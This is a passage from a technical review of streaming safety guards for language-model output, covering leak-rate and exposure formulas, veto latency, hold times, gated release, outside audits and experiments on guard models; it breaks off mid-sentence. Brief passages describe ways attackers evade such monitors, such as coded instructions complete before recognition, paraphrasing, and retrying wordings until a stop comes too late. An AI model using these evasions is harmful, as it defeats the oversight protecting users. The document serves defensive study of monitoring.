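Kavumba and colleagues' results for their largest guard illustrate the formula. Of 813 harmful answers, the guard missed 4.9% and caught another 2.5% only after the harmful sentence had ended. If the end of that sentence is the commit point, these late catches make up 2.6% of the 95.1% of answers it detected. The leak probability is then 0.049 + 0.951 × 0.026, or about 7.4%.

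That test gave the guard one token at a time and recorded the position of its first alarm, so it left out veto latency, and all the lateness came from evidence delay. On a live service, veto latency would push more of the detected cases past the commit point. If it raised the late share from 2.6% to 10%, the leak probability would nearly double, to about 14%. A guard that reacted instantly to the first harmful token would still leak the 4.9% that it never recognises.

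### How many harmful tokens get out

The leak probability measures only whether an answer is stopped in time. For text, it is often more useful to know how much the user saw. Suppose the model generates $v$ tokens per second, the guard needs $k$ harmful tokens before it has enough evidence, and the service holds each token for $B$ seconds before showing it.

1. The model takes $k/v$ seconds to write the $k$ tokens, which is the evidence delay.
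2. The stop takes effect $V$ seconds later. In that time the model writes another $vV$ tokens, for a total of $k + vV$ since harm onset.
3. The display runs $B$ seconds behind the model, so the last $vB$ of those tokens are still hidden when the stop takes effect, and the service discards them.

The number of harmful tokens shown is therefore

$$N = \max\big(0,\; k + v(V - B)\big)$$

On a service with no hold time, a guard might need 12 tokens of evidence and have a veto latency of 0.15 s. At 100 tokens per second, 12 harmful tokens appear before the guard has enough evidence and 15 more before the stop takes effect, so the user sees 27. At 1,000 tokens per second, the user sees 162.

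| Tokens per second | Shown before sufficient evidence | Shown during the veto latency | Total harmful tokens shown | Hold time that would bring the total to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 0.75 s |
| 100 | 12 | 15 | 27 | 0.27 s |
| 1,000 | 12 | 150 | 162 | 0.162 s |

Faster generation enlarges the reaction term, $vV$, but not the evidence term, $k$. The two are equal at a speed of $k/V$, which is 80 tokens per second in this example. Below that speed, most of the exposure comes from waiting for evidence, so a guard that recognises harm from fewer tokens would help most. Above it, the operator gains more by cutting the veto latency. At 1,000 tokens per second, even a guard that needed only one harmful token would let out 151 harmful tokens.

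A faster model needs a shorter hold time because the evidence arrives sooner, but the required hold never falls below the veto latency. A user of a very fast service might not notice a hold of 0.162 s, but without it could see a whole paragraph of harmful text.

The formula also shows when a late veto still helps. Suppose the instructions in the pesticide answer become useful only at the 80th harmful token. At 100 tokens per second, the guard in the example stops the answer in time, after 27 tokens, but the same guard would stop the same answer too late at 1,000 tokens per second.

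To choose a hold time, an operator needs to know how long the slowest checks take, because a hold time based on the average veto latency may let harmful text through. Suppose the latency is 0.15 s for 95% of answers but 1.15 s for the other 5%, because their checks wait in a queue. With a hold time of 0.27 s and a speed of 100 tokens per second, users see nothing from 19 out of 20 harmful answers, but they see 100 harmful tokens from the remaining one.

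The formula assumes that the model writes at a steady speed and that everything after harm onset is harmful. If the harmful passage is only 20 tokens long, for instance, an estimate of 27 leaked tokens is too high. Cao and colleagues avoid the second assumption in their measure for video by counting only the frames between the onset and the stop that an automatic judge flags as harmful.

### Realistic values for evidence and latency

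Twelve tokens is within the range researchers have measured. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares three guards on harmful answers. Their median delays after harm onset were 5 to 7 tokens with a false-alarm budget of 5%, and 8 to 17 tokens with a budget of 1%.

Itkin's work on hallucinations explains why fewer false alarms cost more tokens. Each token after the onset supplies some evidence that the text has changed, and the detector has to collect enough of it to be confident. If $\gamma$ is the average number of normal tokens between false alarms and $I$ is the average evidence per token, then the theory of change detection gives an approximate lower limit on the average delay:

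$$\text{delay} \gtrsim \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

Itkin estimates $I$ at about 3.5 for a set of 33 measurements taken at each token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit is about 1.3 tokens. That rate would produce a false alarm in nearly every answer, which a live service could hardly tolerate. With one false alarm per 100,000 tokens, the limit would still be only 3.3 tokens.

Real detectors were much slower. The fastest took 11 to 13 tokens on the onsets they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. Itkin puts the delay at 56 to 66 tokens when missed onsets are included. The detectors were slow mainly because the learned score used less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements. Harmful instructions may be easier or harder to recognise than hallucinations, so these numbers can't be used directly as $k$. They do show that a detector can have a short average delay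 on the onsets it catches and still have a high miss rate, which is why the leak formula treats the two separately.

The guard's computation accounts for part of the veto latency. Lenin and colleagues measured 22.2 ms per token when their guard checked one answer, and 23.7 ms when it checked 64 at once. The guard scores each token while the model writes the next one, so it keeps up as long as the model doesn't write tokens faster than the guard scores them.

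At 23.7 ms per token, the guard can score about 42 tokens per second. If the model wrote 100 tokens per second and the guard had to score them one by one, the guard would fall another 13.7 ms behind with every token. After 500 tokens it would be almost 7 seconds behind, and no fixed hold time would be enough for answers of every length. Kavumba and colleagues check for this problem by dividing the guard's time per decision by the model's time per token. A guard could avoid the backlog by scoring several tokens in one step. Lenin and colleagues also expect that an optimisation they did not use would make their guard considerably faster.

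Guards that write out their reasoning before a verdict are slower still. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that such a guard must run once for every token of reasoning and once more for the verdict, while a classifier runs only once. At 10 ms per run, 100 tokens of reasoning take about a second, during which a model that writes 100 tokens per second shows the user about 100 more tokens.

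Waiting for a chunk to fill can add just as much. An example configuration from NVIDIA sends tokens to the user immediately but checks them only when 200 have accumulated. If the decisive evidence is equally likely to arrive anywhere in the chunk, the guard waits for about 100 more tokens on average. In the worked example, this would raise the exposure at 100 tokens per second from 27 tokens to about 127. Because this part of the veto latency is a fixed number of tokens, a faster model exposes no more text during it, though it does expose more during the guard's computation.

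### What gated release changes

Under gated release, a slow guard makes the user wait but no longer lets text out, so the veto latency drops out of both formulas. The output still leaks if the guard misses the harm, or if the harm is complete before there is enough evidence to recognise it:

$$P(\text{leak}) = p_{\text{miss}} + (1 - p_{\text{miss}})\,P(C < D \mid \text{detected})$$

Here $C$ and $D$ are positions in the text, since timing no longer matters. If the commit point is again the end of the harmful sentence, a gate that releases each token as soon as the guard approves it has a leak rate of roughly 7.4%, the figure calculated from Kavumba and colleagues' results.

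As an example of premature approval, suppose a service releases text in pieces of 20 tokens, the guard needs 12 harmful tokens to detect harm, and the harm begins 15 tokens into a piece. That piece contains only 5 harmful tokens, so the guard approves it and the user sees them. The next piece brings the total to 12, and the guard withholds it.

A guard that needs $k$ tokens can let out at most $k - 1$ in this way, or 11 in the example, at any generation speed. If the harm is equally likely to begin anywhere in a 20-token piece, the guard lets out 3.3 on average. A gate that released single tokens would let out 11 every time. Larger pieces therefore leak less, though the user waits longer for each one.

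In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) considers a simple rule that forbids two particular words in the same answer. The monitor releases the chunk with the first word, because that word is allowed on its own, and withholds the chunk with the second. Frost proves that this monitor makes the same decisions as one that rereads the whole text before each release. The proof is about whether the monitor enforces the written rule, which may not cover every kind of harm. The released word in this example is harmless without the other, but the opening steps of a dangerous procedure may be harmful on their own.

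Some harmful output also gets through gating. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, a video generator without a monitor showed an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81. A video model that checked every chunk before release cut that to 0.91. The true figure is probably higher, because an automatic judge counted the harmful frames, and it recognised only 82.8% of the harm that 50 human reviewers found in a sample.

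A time limit can bring the race back. If a gate releases the output when the guard hasn't returned a verdict in time, as Microsoft's filter does, a slow check again causes a leak, and the time limit acts as the hold time.

### Where the analogy fails

Psychologists have to infer the SSRT, but operators of AI services don't need to, because their software can record when the model generated each token, when the guard reached its verdict and when the last token left. These records lack only the moment when the evidence became sufficient. The operator can find it afterwards by giving the answer to the guard again, one token at a time, and noting where the guard first has enough evidence to decide on a veto. If someone has also marked where the harm began, the operator can calculate the evidence delay and the veto latency by subtraction.

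The records have to cover the whole path to the user. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) measured how long listeners waited for three voice agents to answer. For two of the agents, the software also reported its own response time, which was 9% and 22% shorter than the listener's wait. Most of the difference was the time the sound took to travel to and from the agent. The two agents' reported times were almost equal, but listeners waited about half a second longer for one than for the other.

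Another difference is that part of a text can reach the user before a monitor stops the rest, whereas a key press either happens or doesn't. But people can also begin to move before they stop themselves. Jana, Hannah and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, recorded finger muscle activity in 42 people. On about half of the successful stops, the muscles became active but relaxed again without pressing the key.

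These partial responses allowed Jana and colleagues to time stopping directly. Muscle activity began to fall 147 ms after the stop signal on average, 60 ms earlier than the SSRT estimated from key presses. When they counted any muscle activity as a failure to stop, the estimated SSRT was 157 ms, not significantly different from the direct measurement. Most of the gap seems to come from the time between the last chance to stop and the key press. An auditor who judges stopping by whether an email has reached an inbox would make a similar error, because the estimate would include the delivery time.

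An agent's action is more like a key press than text is. *StepSafe* (2026), which scores monitors for agents, gives no credit for prevention if a monitor intervenes after the last action it could have blocked in time.

The standard race model also assumes that going and stopping are independent, but on an AI service they may share hardware. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that a model took 18.7 ms per token without its guard and 21.0 ms with it. Measuring the model's speed with the guard switched off would therefore overestimate it by about 12%. A busy server may also slow the model and the guard together. If the speed halves from 100 to 50 tokens per second while the veto latency doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 s, the user still sees 15 tokens during the veto latency. If only the guard slows down, the user sees 30.

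The text also affects both processes, since it determines how soon the harm is complete and how soon the guard can recognise it. Suppose half of all harmful answers are blunt, with the harm complete after 10 tokens and recognisable after 5. In the other half, the harm is complete after 60 tokens and recognisable after 40. If the veto latency is negligible, every veto comes in time. But someone who knew only the separate distributions of the two times and assumed they were independent would expect a quarter of cases to combine harm at 10 tokens with recognition at 40, and would predict a leak rate of 25%.

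An attacker would aim for the opposite pattern, with short, coded instructions that are complete early but recognisable only late. If the quick harms in the example were always the ones that took 40 tokens to recognise, half of all answers would leak. An operator therefore needs the completion time and the recognition time for each answer to calculate a leak rate, or at least some idea of how the two vary together.

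### Measuring a monitor from outside

An outside auditor, such as a regulator or researcher without access to the service's records, can see when each piece of text arrived and where the stream ended. For streamed text, this may make a race model unnecessary. An auditor who knows which token gives the guard sufficient evidence can measure the time from that token's arrival to the last token's arrival, which equals the veto latency minus the hold time, $V - B$. The auditor cannot determine $V$ and $B$ separately, because a service with a veto latency of 0.5 s and a hold time of 0.4 s looks the same as one with a veto latency of 0.1 s and no hold. Both expose the user to the same amount of text.

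The auditor could also estimate $k$ by testing at different generation speeds, because the exposed-token formula is a straight line in $v$ with slope $V - B$ and intercept $k$. In the worked example, raising the speed by 900 tokens per second raises the exposure by 135 tokens, from 27 to 162, so the slope is 0.15 s and the intercept is 12 tokens. The method works only if the same guard monitors a fast and a slow model with the same latency on both, and if the auditor knows where the harm starts in each test. If the guard waits for chunks to fill, the estimate of $k$ will include that wait.

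Arrival times don't always show when the model generated the text. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who use response times to learn what a service has in its cache. The defence delays the whole visible stream while the model keeps generating, and leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged. An outsider can still measure the generation speed, but not when generation began. If the monitor reads the tokens as the model produces them, the delay also acts as a hold time.

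Popoca Moran and colleagues' study includes something close to an outside audit of how quickly voice agents stop speaking. They played a recorded interruption one second after the agent began speaking and timed how long the agent took to fall silent. The median times for the three agents were 344, 878 and 1,242 ms, and the two longer times include the delay between the agent and the measuring program. Before the tests, they checked their method with a simulated agent that stopped after a known time.

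Popoca Moran and colleagues also watched what happened when nobody interrupted. One agent fell silent at 13 of 29 such moments, so some of its apparent reactions to interruptions may have been ordinary pauses. An auditor of text monitors would need the same comparison, because output can stop without a veto when an answer ends naturally or the model declines to continue. Working from outside also limited what the study could learn from response times. For the agent built on OpenAI's speech model, about 1.4 s of the usual wait passed in the network and OpenAI's service, and the researchers could not determine which part of the service caused it.

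An SSRT-style estimate becomes useful when a successful veto leaves nothing to time. An agent either sends an email or doesn't, and a short answer may arrive all at once. The auditor could then use the integration method, but only under several conditions:

- **A stop signal with a known time.** The operator could set the guard to block a harmless test phrase, which the auditor then places at different points before the action. The phrase has to pass through the same guard as real harm, since a simple word filter might catch it much sooner. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, use a similar arrangement to test speech models: a simulator decides when to interrupt, while the recorded interruption stays the same.
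- **Matching runs without the phrase.** These show how long the action normally takes. The monitor has to stay on during them, in case it slows the agent down.
- **A real race.** Later phrases should let more actions escape. If the service holds every action until the guard approves it, the timing of the phrase won't matter and there is no veto latency to infer.
- **Enough close races.** Verbruggen and colleagues' limits on the number of stop trials and the failure rate apply here too. Their minimum number of trials comes from simulations of human responses, so an auditor should repeat the simulations with the longer delays that queues can cause.
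- **No sign of dependence.** The same check applies as for people: actions that escape should be faster on average than those in the matching runs.
- **Stable conditions.** The model, the guard and the load on the service should stay the same. The operator also must not restrict the auditor's account after repeated violations.

Suppose an auditor does 200 matching runs in which an agent sends an email. In the test runs, the phrase appears 2.5 s after the start on average, and 40% of the emails escape. Since 40% of 200 is 80, the auditor takes the 80th fastest matching run. It lasts 2.9 s, so the estimated veto latency is 2.9 − 2.5 = 0.4 s.

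Some of those escapes may be misses, which inflate the estimate just as trigger failures do. To find out how many, the auditor can place the phrase early enough for even a slow veto to come in time, and then make the same correction.

The result would still include any time between the last chance to cancel the email and the moment the auditor sees it. It would leave out nearly all of the evidence delay, because the guard can recognise the test phrase immediately. A service could therefore do well in this audit and still respond too slowly to real harm that takes a paragraph to recognise.

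## Experiments on monitors that check text as it is shown

Most guard models are trained on complete answers, each with one label for the whole text. A guard that checks text as it is shown has to classify unfinished answers, so its designers must first decide how a fragment should be labeled. Researchers have tried three main training targets and measured how early the resulting guards stop harmful text.

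### Three training targets

Suppose that, after its paragraphs on safety, the pesticide answer continues "To make the compound, first mix". Training requires a target for each of these tokens.

One option is to label each token as harmful or not, as Li and colleagues do for their Streaming Content Monitor. For example, "compound" and "mix" count as harmful, but "the" does not. A separate rule sets how many harmful tokens to allow before stopping the output.

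Another way to label training text is to find the boundary, the first token at which the text so far is unsafe. Tokens before the boundary are labeled "safe" and the rest are labeled "unsafe", even those in a harmless closing sentence such as a reminder to wear gloves. Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained on labels of this kind.

The third is a forecast, the average harmfulness of a fragment's plausible continuations, which Kavumba and colleagues use to train their guard, StreamGuard.

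### Counting harmful tokens

To train on harmful tokens, Li and colleagues needed answers with a label on every word, so they built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 requests and answers. Many answers came from an existing safety dataset, and an uncensored language model wrote additional harmful ones. A language model then split each answer into sentences and marked the harmful sentences. In those sentences, every noun, verb and adjective counts as harmful, and grammatical words such as "of" count as harmless.

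These labels are crude. An ordinary noun such as "email" is labeled harmful if its sentence is harmful, and the labels show only which sentence the harm starts in, not where in that sentence. But the two alternatives that Li and colleagues tried worked less well. One marked tokens whose probability differed greatly between an uncensored model and its safety-trained counterpart. The other had a language model delete as few words as possible to make the text harmless. The researchers compared the methods by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful answers a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A small monitor scored 97.9 when trained on the noun-and-verb labels, and 89.9 and 92.8 with the alternatives.

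Training minimises a sum of three penalties, or losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{tok} + (1-\alpha)L_{hol} + \beta L_{logic}$$

The first, $L_{tok}$, penalises wrong scores for single tokens. The second, $L_{hol}$, penalises a wrong verdict on the whole answer, which a second scorer gives at the last token. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The third penalises one kind of contradiction between the two scorers, a harmful answer in which no token looks harmful:

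$$L_{logic} = -\log\big(1 - c_{hol} + c_{hol}\,c_{tok}\big)$$

Here $c_{hol}$ is the probability that the whole answer is harmful, and $c_{tok}$ is the highest score of any token in it. If $c_{hol}$ is 0.9 and $c_{tok}$ is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. Raising $c_{tok}$ to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. This loss is meant to make the token scores reflect how answers tend to turn out. Without it, the largest monitor caught 92.4% of harmful answers instead of 97.2%. After training, Li and colleagues discard the whole-answer scorer and use only the token scores.

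The monitor uses the delay-$k$ rule, which stops an answer once it contains $k$ harmful-looking tokens, even if they aren't consecutive. As $k$ grows from 1 to 10, precision (the share of stopped answers that are harmful) rises from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful answers that the monitor stops) falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. The main experiments use $k = 4$.

Since the count never resets, false flags add up in long answers. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless token in 500, and these errors were independent, then with $k = 4$ it would stop about 14% of harmless 1,000-token answers and about 85% of harmless 3,000-token ones. Harmless answers in FineHarm average only about 216 words, so the published results provide little evidence about this problem.

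On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words.

These percentages are measured from the start of the answer, not from harm onset, so they don't give the evidence delay. A stop at 18%, for example, is prompt only if the harm began shortly before that point. The percentages also depend heavily on answer length. *SentGuard* reports shares from 4.67% to 26.69% on different benchmarks, but its figures for tokens saved imply that the guard read only about 16 to 23 tokens on each.

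### Why a full-text classifier struggles with fragments

A simpler approach is to take a classifier trained on complete answers and rerun it after every token. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes, on which they also built their own monitor. The table shows the share of harmless answers that each version wrongly flagged.

| Model size (parameters) | Full-text classifier on whole answers | Full-text classifier on fragments | Streaming Content Monitor |
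|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

The full-text classifiers raised many false alarms on fragments even though Li and colleagues had chosen the most favourable stopping rule for each. The two larger classifiers had to give ten tokens a score of at least 0.9 before an answer counted as harmful. In an answer of several hundred tokens, a classifier trained only on complete texts has several hundred chances to misjudge a fragment.

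The 7-billion-parameter result may exaggerate the problem. That classifier also did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one on complete answers, so its training may have gone less well. But false alarms rose at every size, so a developer can't assume that a classifier that scores well on complete answers will work on a stream.

### Finding the boundary

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of guards built on Qwen3 language models. The streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has two heads, which are small classifiers attached to the model's final layer. One classifies the user's request once it is complete. The other classifies the answer after every token and gives probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and for the type of harm. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (the strict setting) or as safe (the loose setting).

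To find the boundary in a harmful answer, Zhao and colleagues apply two tests to each token:

1. Several language models continue the text from that token. The token passes if another guard judges at least 85% of the completed answers to be unsafe or controversial.
2. A large language model judges the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The token passes if the text is already unsafe.

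The boundary is the first token that passes both tests. The first test alone would often place it too early, because some models write harmful text after a harmless opening. That test is a forecast much like StreamGuard's, and the second test removes the forecasting.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only after it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. An isolated error has no lasting effect, unlike in the delay-$k$ rule.

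Zhao and colleagues measured the guard's timing on answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. People marked sentences because they rarely agreed on the exact token. The guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence in about 86.0% of 813 answers. Another 569 samples included the model's reasoning, the text it writes to work through a request before answering. Reasoning is less structured and harder to judge. The guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these samples.

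The researchers had removed all samples on which the annotators disagreed. These probably included many answers that become harmful gradually, which are the ones where a guard is most likely to be late.

The token-level design saves a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a guard that rereads the whole answer so far after every 32 new tokens. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, that guard processes 16,896 tokens in total, while Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token once. Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 scores averaged about two points lower than those of the version that reads complete answers.

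### Forecasting harmful continuations

Kavumba and colleagues use sampling to estimate how harmful a partial answer is likely to become. For each training fragment, four language models write four continuations each. An existing guard scores all 16 completed answers, and the average score becomes the fragment's training target. An opening such as "The" gets a low target even in an answer that turns out harmful, because most texts that begin this way are harmless.

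They then compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on Zhao and colleagues' 813 harmful answers, using the same rule of two consecutive unsafe verdicts for both. They measured false-alarm rates on a separate set of harmless answers that superficially resemble harmful ones.

| Guard (parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict (0.6 billion) | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |
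| StreamGuard (1 billion) | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict (4 billion) | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard (3 billion) | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict (8 billion) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard (8 billion) | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the answers on time, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The whole gain came from fewer misses. StreamGuard was late slightly more often, so this test gives no evidence that forecasting makes a guard faster, even though speed is the main attraction of forecasting.

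The test may be too coarse to show such an advantage. It counts a guard as on time if it fires by the end of the unsafe sentence, because the annotators marked sentences, not tokens. If that sentence is 30 tokens long, a guard that fires at the third token and one that fires at the thirtieth both count as on time. Without a hold time, the second guard would let the user read almost the whole sentence.

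The unsafe sentence comes first in 91% of the 813 answers, so only about 73 resemble the pesticide example, in which the answer starts out harmless and turns harmful later. Because all 813 answers are harmful, a guard that stopped every answer at the second token would be on time in every case. The false-alarm column is needed to rule out a guard succeeding this way.

Changing the training target can affect lateness more than the choice between the two guards. When Kavumba and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, it was on time in 95.1% of cases and late in 1.2%, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. When they used the lowest score, it was on time in 82.5% and late in 9.0%, with 4.1% false alarms.

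How often the guard was on time also depended on which model wrote the continuations. It was on time in 93.8% of cases when a single Llama 3 model wrote them all, and in 85.9% when a single Qwen2.5 model of similar size did. A forecast trained on one model's output may therefore be wrong about another's.

The two guards are also less independent than the comparison suggests. The scores for StreamGuard's training targets came from a Qwen3Guard model that reads complete answers. If that model fails to recognise some kind of harm, StreamGuard will probably learn to miss it too.

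### Can the guard keep up?

These timings all count tokens, so they leave out the time the guard takes to compute a verdict. Kavumba and colleagues separately timed seven versions of StreamGuard and two Llama 3 models that generate text. They averaged 100 runs, each of which started with 1,024 tokens in place and timed the next 1,024. The guards took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision. The generator with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 ms per token, and the one with 70 billion took 99.2 ms.

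The researchers divide the guard's decision time $r$ by the generator's average time per token $\bar g$ to get the decision ratio $\rho$. From it they estimate how many extra tokens reach the user while the guard is computing:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{\bar g}, \qquad L_{extra} = \max\big(0,\ \lceil \rho \rceil - 1\big)$$

The brackets around $\rho$ mean rounding up to a whole number. If $\rho$ is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token and no extra tokens are shown. Every combination in the test had a $\rho$ below 1. The highest was 9.5 / 9.8 = 0.969, for the largest guard with the smaller generator.

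With a faster generator that takes 1 ms per token, the same guard has a ratio of 9.5, which rounds up to 10, so about nine extra tokens get through. The fastest guard, at 2.4 ms, would let two through. These tokens correspond to the $vV$ term in the exposed-token formula, with the guard's computation as the only veto latency, and are in addition to the tokens the guard needs as evidence.

Nine tokens is also the best case, in which the guard can start on the newest token immediately. If the guard has to score every token in turn, it falls further behind with each one, and by the time it has scored token 100, the generator is 850 tokens ahead.

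The measurements are averages, so they do not show how long the slowest decisions take. A guard that averages 9.5 ms next to a generator at 9.8 ms has a margin of only 0.3 ms, and whenever it takes 9.9 ms, one more token gets out. The measurements also come from a single software setup. Kavumba and colleagues expect faster software to speed up both guards and generators, so the ratio between their times could rise or fall. The test covers only the guard's computation, not the rest of the veto latency.

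Throughput figures can make a guard look faster than it is. Lenin and colleagues report that their guard takes 0.37 ms per token when it checks 64 answers at once. That figure is the 23.7 ms step time divided by 64, but each answer still waits the full 23.7 ms for its next verdict. With a generator that takes 9.8 ms per token, the decision ratio would therefore be 2.4, not 0.04. A step took 22.6 ms after 128 tokens and 22.8 ms after 1,024, so the delay barely grows with the length of the answer.

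### Reading the generator's own activations

A separate guard has to process text that the generator has already processed. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, object that running a moderation model with billions of parameters adds an extra stage of computation. With almost no extra computation, a small classifier, often called a probe, can instead judge the text from the generator's activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to the next token.

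ShieldHead attaches such a classifier to the generator's last layer, next to the part that picks the next token, and scores every token. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, a different team from the one behind the Streaming Content Monitor, argue that the latest token's activations are a poor basis for a verdict. They mainly serve to predict the next word, and a harmless closing remark can hide harm earlier in the text. Kelp therefore keeps a running memory of risk, which it updates at every token:

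$$s'_t = (1 - z_t)\,s_{t-1} + z_t\,\hat{s}_t$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the old memory, $\hat{s}_t$ is the new value computed from the latest token, and $z_t$ is a learned weight. Strong evidence of harm pushes $z_t$ towards 1, so the memory changes quickly. With weak evidence, $z_t$ stays small and most of the old memory remains. Kelp then extrapolates the latest change to anticipate rising risk, but in use it adds only 1/2,048 of that change, which seems too little to make much difference.

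Kelp needs only one label for each answer, with no labels on tokens or boundaries. Its training treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, it penalises scores that jump around or fall. To check that the start of an answer is usually harmless, Li, Wu and colleagues had a language model find the first harmful word in each harmful answer. It was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of cases.

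This is compatible with a test set in which 91% of harmful answers have an unsafe first sentence, since the fifteenth word can still belong to that sentence. It is harder to reconcile with Lenin and colleagues' observation that nearly every harmful answer in typical collections is harmful from its first token. The datasets differ, and the definitions may differ too. One labeller may look for the first harmful word, another for the point where the model starts to comply. A guard that fires at the fifth token would be early by the first definition and late by the second, so evidence delays from different papers are hard to compare.

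Kelp adds little computation. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model took 22.68 seconds to write 1,024 tokens without Kelp and 23.10 seconds with it, a difference of about 0.4 ms per token. Kelp runs in step with the generator, so a slow probe would delay the text without letting more of it through before a veto. If Kelp still needed 0.4 ms per token with a generator that took 1 ms per token, the answer would take about 40% longer to arrive.

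Li, Wu and colleagues also tested ShieldHead. When a single harmful-looking token was enough to stop an answer, ShieldHead scored an F1 of 33.1 on one benchmark and Kelp scored 83.3. When only the verdict at the end counted, ShieldHead scored 58.5 and Kelp scored 84.6. The researchers rebuilt competing monitors that had no public training code, so ShieldHead's scores may understate the original's performance. The gap between its two scores still shows how much harder it is to be right at every token than at the end.

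In another test, Kelp reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%. The researchers replaced every flagged answer, including the text before the alarm, with a refusal. A service that shows text immediately could not do that, so the 2.0% includes harmful answers that Kelp missed but not those it caught late.

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) present SIREN, a monitor that uses activations from all of a model's layers. They first train a simple classifier on each layer to find the activations that best indicate harm, then combine those activations. They found the middle layers more informative than the last layer, which ShieldHead and Qwen3Guard-Stream use.

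SIREN was not trained on partial text. For a stream, it averages the activations over all tokens so far and classifies the average. Jiao and colleagues tested this on reasoning text in which people had marked the unsafe passage. SIREN caught more harmful cases than Qwen3Guard-Stream by the end of the passage and at every later point up to 256 tokens after it. Like the StreamGuard test, this test measures whether the monitor fired by the end of a harmful passage, not how soon it fired after the passage began.

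Averaging could make SIREN slow to flag the pesticide answer, because after 500 harmless tokens, 20 harmful ones make up less than 4% of the average. Jiao and colleagues give an example in which the score rises as soon as the reasoning turns dangerous, but one example can't establish how often that happens. They also estimate that SIREN needs about a quarter of the computation of a guard that writes out its verdict. Because they count arithmetic operations rather than milliseconds, the estimate can't be converted into a veto latency.

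*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe works only with the model it was trained on. It can't protect a model whose activations are hidden, as they are in most commercial APIs, and it can't check a request before the model starts processing it. The company that runs the model has access to the activations, but a customer building an app on it usually needs a separate guard.

### What replayed answers cannot show

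In nearly all these experiments, the monitor reads stored answers one token at a time. Li, Wu and colleagues object that these answers usually come from other, often older, models than the one the monitor will protect. They built a benchmark from the answers of ten current models and tested a version of Kelp for one Qwen3 model. They found that it worked almost as well when trained on a larger Qwen3 model's answers as on the smaller model's own, but notably worse when trained on a Llama model's answers, especially when a single token could stop the text. Results from one model's answers may therefore not hold for another's.

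If the stored answers come from the right model, replaying them is a fair way to measure evidence delay, because a monitor that only stops text doesn't change the words before the stop and would have received the same words live. But a replay has no queue, network or text already on its way to the screen, so it can't measure the full veto latency.

Many benchmark scores ignore timing. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming monitors, counts an answer as caught if the monitor triggers at any point, so a monitor could get a perfect score even if it never triggered before the last token.

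The mix of answers in FineHarm is also unrealistic, since almost half are harmful. If only one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the largest Streaming Content Monitor kept its FineHarm error rates, then out of a million answers it would stop about 970 harmful ones and almost 23,000 harmless ones. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because more than a third of FineHarm's harmless answers respond to harmful requests and may be unusually hard to judge. But an operator would probably still have to raise $k$ or the score threshold, and the monitor would then stop harmful answers later than the published 18%.

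Stored answers written before the monitor existed also don't include attempts to evade it. Zhao and colleagues warn that users may get past Qwen3Guard by paraphrasing or disguising their requests. An attacker could also try different wordings until the monitor stopped an answer too late.

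## Experiments on holding text back until it is checked

A guard that checks text already on its way to the user must stop harmful text before it arrives. A service can remove this deadline by holding new text in a buffer until the guard approves it. The user then waits longer, and some harmful text still gets through because it looks harmless when the guard checks it.

### Writing and checking at the same time

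The simplest buffer makes the model stop after each piece of text and wait for a verdict. *SentGuard* describes a guard that avoids most of this waiting by working one piece behind the model:

1. The model writes the first piece. The user sees nothing yet.
2. The guard checks the first piece while the model writes the second.
3. If the guard approves, the service shows the first piece. The guard then judges the first two pieces together while the model writes the third.
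4. If the guard objects, the service discards the rejected piece and anything the model has written since, and ends or rewrites the answer.

SentGuard calls the pieces sentences, but its program also cuts the text at commas, so an average piece is only about 10 tokens long. The program has no special rule for decimal points, so it would cut "2.5 grams" in two.

The developers estimated the added delay by replaying stored answers as simulated streams. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 ms on average. If the model waits for every check, the delay is 16 × 36 = 576 ms at any generation speed. If checks overlap with writing, the delay is

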